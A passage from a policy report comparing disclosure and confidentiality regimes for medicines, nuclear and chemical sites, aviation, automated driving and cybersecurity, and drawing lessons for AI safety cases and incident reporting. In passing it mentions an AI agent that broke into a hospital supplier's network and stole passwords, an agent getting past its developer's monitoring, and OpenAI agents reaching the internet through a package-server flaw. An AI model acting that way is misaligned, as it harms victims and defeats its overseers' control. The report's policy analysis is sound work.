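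The policy's main weakness has been its dependence on the agency's resources. The agency suspended new publications in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and later made an exception for Covid medicines. It resumed in September 2023, starting with medicines that contain new active substances, and planned to add most other major applications from 2025. During the suspension, people could still request individual reports, but they had to know what to ask for and wait for the agency to process the request. The agency also planned to publish data on individual patients in a second phase, which had not begun when publication resumed.

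### PTC Therapeutics v EMA

The leading court case concerns one of those individual requests, made under the general EU law on access to documents rather than Policy 0070. PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna, a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys the muscles. In 2015 another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for PTC's report on a clinical trial. The agency decided to release most of it, but removed details including batch numbers and references to discussions with American regulators.

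PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential, because a competitor could use it as a guide to winning approval for its own medicine. An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice's judges, agreed that the presumption should apply. The Court rejected the argument in January 2020, holding that an EU institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality where the law recognises one, but never has to. If the institution examines the document itself, a company that objects must show how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm its interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

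The ruling also matters for the model reports that AI developers send to the AI Office, because the same access law applies to them. Even if the European Commission may presume that these reports are confidential, a developer cannot force it to do so. The developer of the hacking model would have to explain how revealing that its monitoring trial used only 50 attacks would cause harm, and could not rely on the sensitivity of the rest of the safety case.

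PTC lost, but a judge had suspended the release in 2016 while the case was pending. The final ruling came more than four years after the agency's decision, and few frontier AI models stay in use that long.

### What would carry over to AI

| | Nuclear power, US | Chemical sites, EU | Chemical sites, US | Medicines, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the full file | The NRC | The national authority | The EPA, which shares it with other officials | The European Medicines Agency |
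| Who decides what to withhold | The NRC, after a sworn request | The authority, with or without a request | Congress and two agencies, for all sites together | The agency, after a justified proposal |
| How to contest a refusal | Records request and lawsuit; protective order for parties to a hearing | Reconsideration, then court | No procedure for a single scenario | Review by the agency, then the EU courts |
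| What went wrong | Secrecy about a whole plant hid a uranium leak | Residents of Rouen waited five days for a list of chemicals | Hardly anyone used the reading rooms | Publication largely stopped for nearly five years |

The sworn justification would be the easiest feature to adopt. California could require a named manager to describe, for every redaction in a published framework or transparency report, the harm that disclosure would cause. The state would not need to license AI models or hire many people to collect these statements. But experience with medicines suggests that written reasons are not enough unless someone reads them and can refuse the redactions.

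The AI Office is in the best position to do that, because it already has the full model reports. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice could send it their proposed public summaries with a reason for each cut, and the office could decide which cuts to allow. It would need new authority to overrule developers, and more staff to avoid interruptions like those to Policy 0070.

Seveso III's minimum content for an amended report is also worth copying. For a safety case, the minimum could include the main claim, the assumptions and the size of each test. Critics could examine the rest under something like the NRC's protective orders, but those depend on a licensing hearing with recognised parties, which AI law does not provide. A legislature would have to decide who could be a party, perhaps consumer groups or independent researchers.

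The chemical reading rooms would need to change more to work for AI. A limit of ten sites a month prevents a reader from comparing thousands of plants, but ten safety cases might cover nearly every large frontier developer. An AI reading room would therefore have to restrict particular details, such as the methods that defeat each company's safeguards. The extra access for local residents does not fit AI either, because a model can harm people anywhere.

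Licensing matters more than any of these details. A company that wants to run a reactor or sell a medicine must satisfy the regulator first, so it cannot avoid an unwelcome decision about confidentiality by leaving the evidence out of its file. In California and New York, no agency has to approve a model before release, so a developer can often leave such evidence out. Hattingh's suggested list of compulsory disclosures would help make up for the missing licence. In the EU, the model report partly serves this purpose, although the AI Office does not approve models in advance.

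The older systems were also built for technology that changes slowly. A medicine contains the same active substance years after its approval, so a trial report that appears months late is still useful. A report on an AI model's safeguards may be out of date by then. An AI regulator should publish the undisputed parts at once, settle disputes over the rest within weeks, and review its restrictions more often. The area that a chlorine leak could reach may stay sensitive for as long as the plant exists, but the steps for exploiting a software weakness can often be published soon after the developer fixes it.

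Finally, engineers and statisticians broadly agree on how to model a gas cloud or analyse a clinical trial, so an outsider who gets the data can check the conclusion. Nobody has a comparable method for turning an AI model's test results into a probability of catastrophe, so even a reader with the complete safety case may be unable to tell whether its conclusion is right.

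## Protected incident reporting in aviation, road vehicles and cybersecurity

The person best placed to report an incident may be the one who made the mistake. Aviation offers such people protection from punishment. US road safety officials rely more on fines for companies that fail to report incidents. In cybersecurity, where much reporting is voluntary, the main questions are who may share a warning and when it becomes public.

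### Reports that go to NASA

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance for an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. On December 1 a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines US pilots, started a reporting programme the next year. It realised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, and asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with funding from the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

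1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened. The top of the form, called the ID strip, carries the reporter's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter. An analyst may also phone the reporter with questions.
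3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes the identifying details from its own records.
4. Reports that receive a full analysis enter a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still make a formal finding, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

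- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

She can keep the strip to herself and produce it only if the FAA pursues her.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports, including 106,087 that year. It had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, but it has no power to order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. Another led an FAA office to discover that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern differently. These examples, both from NASA, show that the reports lead to corrections, but not how many accidents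 the system has prevented. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. A rise could mean more danger or more willingness to report.

A reporting system can also receive more reports than its staff can analyse. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20 per cent.

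An AI version could take reports from engineers at developers and testing firms, but their source would be hard to hide. Aviation has many airlines and thousands of similar flights every day, so removing a name and a date is usually enough to hide a pilot's identity. But if a reader starts with four possible AI developers and each detail rules out half of those left, two details are enough to identify the developer. California's anonymised annual report has the same problem. Colleagues could probably identify the engineer too, since few people work on any one training run.

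The law would therefore have to provide much of the protection that anonymity provides in aviation. Unlike a pilot, an AI engineer has no licence that the FAA could suspend. She is more likely to fear dismissal, which a regulator's promise would not prevent, so the law would have to bind her employer. The developer might need a separate incentive, such as the safe harbours that GovAI proposes.

Destroying the original logs would also be a mistake after a serious AI incident, because investigators need them to check the developer's account. The neutral body could delete the engineer's name and her original message, while the developer kept the logs under a separate duty.

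### Confidential data and public findings

Airlines also give the FAA safety data directly, including recordings from routine flights. Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations lets the agency promise to keep such data confidential. According to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the FAA must first find that the information was provided voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosing it would discourage people from providing more, that receiving it helps the agency do its job, and that keeping it confidential is consistent with that job. The FAA can still use the data to correct a continuing danger or support a criminal investigation, and it can publish summaries without names to explain a rule change.

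The statute behind Part 193 also protects information after the FAA shares it. Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* reproduces the text, which forbids disclosure by any "agency or third party receiving information" from the FAA. New York's own law cannot protect the AI safety summaries that the state may pass to federal agencies, but Congress could do so with a similar provision.

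This protection may not cover the airline's own copy. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal court ordered the airline to give pilots' voluntary safety reports to the families who were suing it. The statute restricts only the FAA and those who receive information from it, and the court declined to create a broader privilege. An AI developer that wanted to keep its explanation of an incident out of lawsuits would need explicit protection from Congress.

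Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires accident investigations to stay separate from any proceedings to assign blame. The investigating authority must keep certain records closed, including cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of releasing a record outweigh the likely harm to the current and future investigations. The final report may include material from these records only where it is relevant to the analysis.

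The authority must publish the final report, if possible within 12 months of the accident. If the investigation takes longer, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary. The public learns what the investigators concluded and which facts they relied on, but does not hear the cockpit voice recording. US law also bars people who sue over an accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but lets them use its investigators' factual reports. This resembles the narrow safe harbour described earlier, in which courts could see an AI developer's logs but not its explanation.

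Investigators keep cockpit recordings confidential partly because pilots might speak less freely if they expected the public to hear them. That reason could also justify keeping interviews with an AI developer's staff confidential, but it hardly applies to an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI would have needed other grounds, such as security or trade secrets, to keep most of the raw extracts out of METR and Redwood's public report.

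A more basic difference is that aviation investigators have legal powers to take wreckage and compel testimony, whereas METR and Redwood worked by invitation.

### Crash reports on automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. They apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash:

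| Type of system | Report within five days | Report by the 15th of the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, which does all the driving at least some of the time | Death; a trip to hospital; an airbag deployment; a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user; a vehicle towed away | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, and some with less |
| Driver assistance, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision | The same, except for vehicles towed away | Nothing |

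A company must report a crash even if it has only read about it in the news and has not confirmed it. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

Under the order, companies can tell whether they must report a crash without knowing why it happened. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted an objective definition of a crash to limit companies' subjective judgement. The order already applies the kind of effect-based duty suggested earlier for AI incidents. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes about two hours to prepare and that it will receive 9,574 a year. Reconstructing an AI agent's actions could take much longer, but a first report could give only the known facts.

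NHTSA does not require companies to report near misses, because this would create extra work for them. The agency also rejected independent verification of each report before submission, because it would delay the warning, and said that it can investigate afterwards. After receiving 14 comments on the order, NHTSA decided in May 2026 to leave it unchanged for now. The agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

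Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. To redact part of a narrative, the company must put brackets around the specific words and send NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA tells companies that it will give no assurance of confidentiality for the other fields, citing the *Argus Leader* decision. An AI regulator could also announce in advance which parts of an incident report it intends to publish.

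NHTSA publishes the data every month without the passages claimed as confidential, and it may not give those passages to state governments either. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that a narrative can be valuable for understanding how a crash happened.

Redaction can keep crash details from the public. Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The company had argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress. In May 2026 it removed the redactions from all 17 reports, which covered crashes in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026.

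In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was standing still, so the secrecy had made Tesla look worse than it needed to. But in two others, a remote operator had taken over a stopped car and driven it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. The other fields gave the speed and the object hit, but only the narrative showed that a person was driving remotely. That fact is very important for fixing the problem and would help a competitor little.

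Crash totals can mislead even when companies hide nothing. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* said in December 2024 that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported to NHTSA. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage and says its reporting order isn't designed for comparing companies. A count of AI incidents would have the same weakness unless readers also knew how much each developer used its agents and how closely it monitored them.

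### What Cruise told each audience

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise gave different accounts to different audiences:

| Audience | What Cruise provided | What was missing |
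|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A statement that focused on the Nissan, and an incomplete video | The dragging |
| State and federal officials, in briefings on October 3 | The full video, or an attempt to play it | Any spoken mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, in writing | Initial crash reports, then a 30-day report | The dragging, until the 30-day report |
| The public | What Cruise told the press | The dragging |

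Cruise's written explanation came later, from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to investigate its response. Cruise said the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had relied on a 45-second video to "speak for itself" in the briefings. But connection problems made it hard or impossible for some officials to see the crucial part, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Two people who had seen the video told reporters that the dragging was easy to miss.

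Some Cruise employees already knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were to brief officials. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. On October 24, the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. According to programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, media outlets also complained that Cruise had misled them.

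Cruise had known the full story for three weeks but had never corrected its press statement. Quinn Emanuel blamed the company's narrow focus on showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. In an internal message quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024), a Cruise spokesman wrote, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press." He may have been right about the law, but the statement Cruise had already chosen to share was misleading.

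Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about 900 jobs, a quarter of its workforce, in December, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, it also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution. The fines, about $2.1 million in total, probably mattered far less to Cruise than losing its permits. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after years of heavy losses.

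Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise intended to deceive regulators in the October 3 briefings. This is consistent with the later admission, which concerned a written report. Smith (2024) noted that the law firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Anyone who hires an outside reviewer after an AI incident will probably face similar questions about whom the review leaves out.

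A public version can omit a detail and still be honest, but it should not lead readers to believe something the full version contradicts. "A Nissan hit the pedestrian first" was true, but readers would naturally have assumed that it covered the main events. Comparing the versions before release, as suggested earlier, should catch misleading omissions like this. If new facts emerge, everyone who received the earlier account, including journalists, should get the correction. No law in the preceding sections clearly requires this.

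### Waymo's suit over its permit file

Waymo, Google's sister company, disclosed a great deal to the DMV and then went to court to stop the department from releasing it. In October 2021 an unidentified person asked the DMV for Waymo's application to run driverless cars. The DMV let Waymo redact the file before releasing it, and the redactions hid even some of the DMV's own questions, according to Government Technology.

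The requester challenged the redactions. Waymo gave up some of them, but the DMV told the company it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued on January 21, 2022. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* describes the company's argument that competitors would benefit from details such as how its cars handle emergencies and how it analyses collisions. A state court in Sacramento ruled for Waymo on February 22.

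The DMV still had the full file, so the dispute concerned only the public's access. The suit was between Waymo and the DMV, which, unlike the European Medicines Agency, had little reason of its own to argue for disclosure. An AI regulator that leaves such disputes to the developer and the courts should at least make sure that someone argues the requester's side. The ruling does not bind other courts, but an AI developer could cite it if California planned to release safety documents that the state's AI law does not exempt from disclosure.

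### Colour labels for onward sharing

Cybersecurity teams often need to warn each other before they can warn everyone. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses one of four colours, and amber has a stricter variant. *System for classifying sensitive information* and doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol* explain the limits. The examples imagine the AI agent from earlier that broke into a hospital supplier's network:

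| Label | Who may receive it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Named recipients only | The passwords the agent stole |
| AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the recipient's organisation who need to know | Which of the supplier's machines are still unsafe |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | How the hospitals can protect themselves |
| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | Signs that other companies can look for in their logs |
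| CLEAR | Anyone | The fact that the attack happened |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires a recipient to get explicit permission from the source before sharing information more widely than its label allows. These labels would fit AI incidents well because they can apply to each part of a warning and tell the recipient immediately what she may do with it. The state laws and the federal practices of October 2026 give a supplier much less guidance about whether it may forward a developer's warning to the hospitals it supplies.

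The labels depend on trust and do not create a legal duty by themselves, so a government agency cannot refuse a records request just because a document is marked "RED". They also do not restrict how a recipient uses the information. A rival developer, unlike a hospital supplier, might learn something commercially valuable about an agent from a description of how it got past its developer's monitoring. Frontier developers would probably need a contract for that kind of sharing. They would also have to define their "community", because GREEN otherwise extends to the whole cybersecurity field, which is too many people to receive a working attack on a weapons filter.

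### Secrets with an end date

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure sets a date for publication, unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, which only limits who may read a warning. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public on an agreed date or after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

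The deadline stops a maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires. This tells users that a problem exists and lets them see whether the maker is late, while giving attackers very little help. In the invented safety case, the public row for unfixed weaknesses works in much the same way.

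The deadline could be shorter for some AI flaws, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair a filter for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything. The flaw in the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet was an ordinary software vulnerability, so the existing procedure suits it.

Other weaknesses have no reliable fix. A developer may block one wording of a jailbreak and find that a slightly different one still works, or that the same method works on competitors' models. The researcher would then have to warn several companies, and one slow company could leave the others' users exposed after the deadline. If the passage would help someone make a biological weapon, repairing the model does not make the information safe to publish. A developer also cannot repair every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights.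 A fixed date suits dangers that come from a repairable flaw. For other dangers, the developer and an independent reviewer could set a date to reconsider the restriction without promising to publish.
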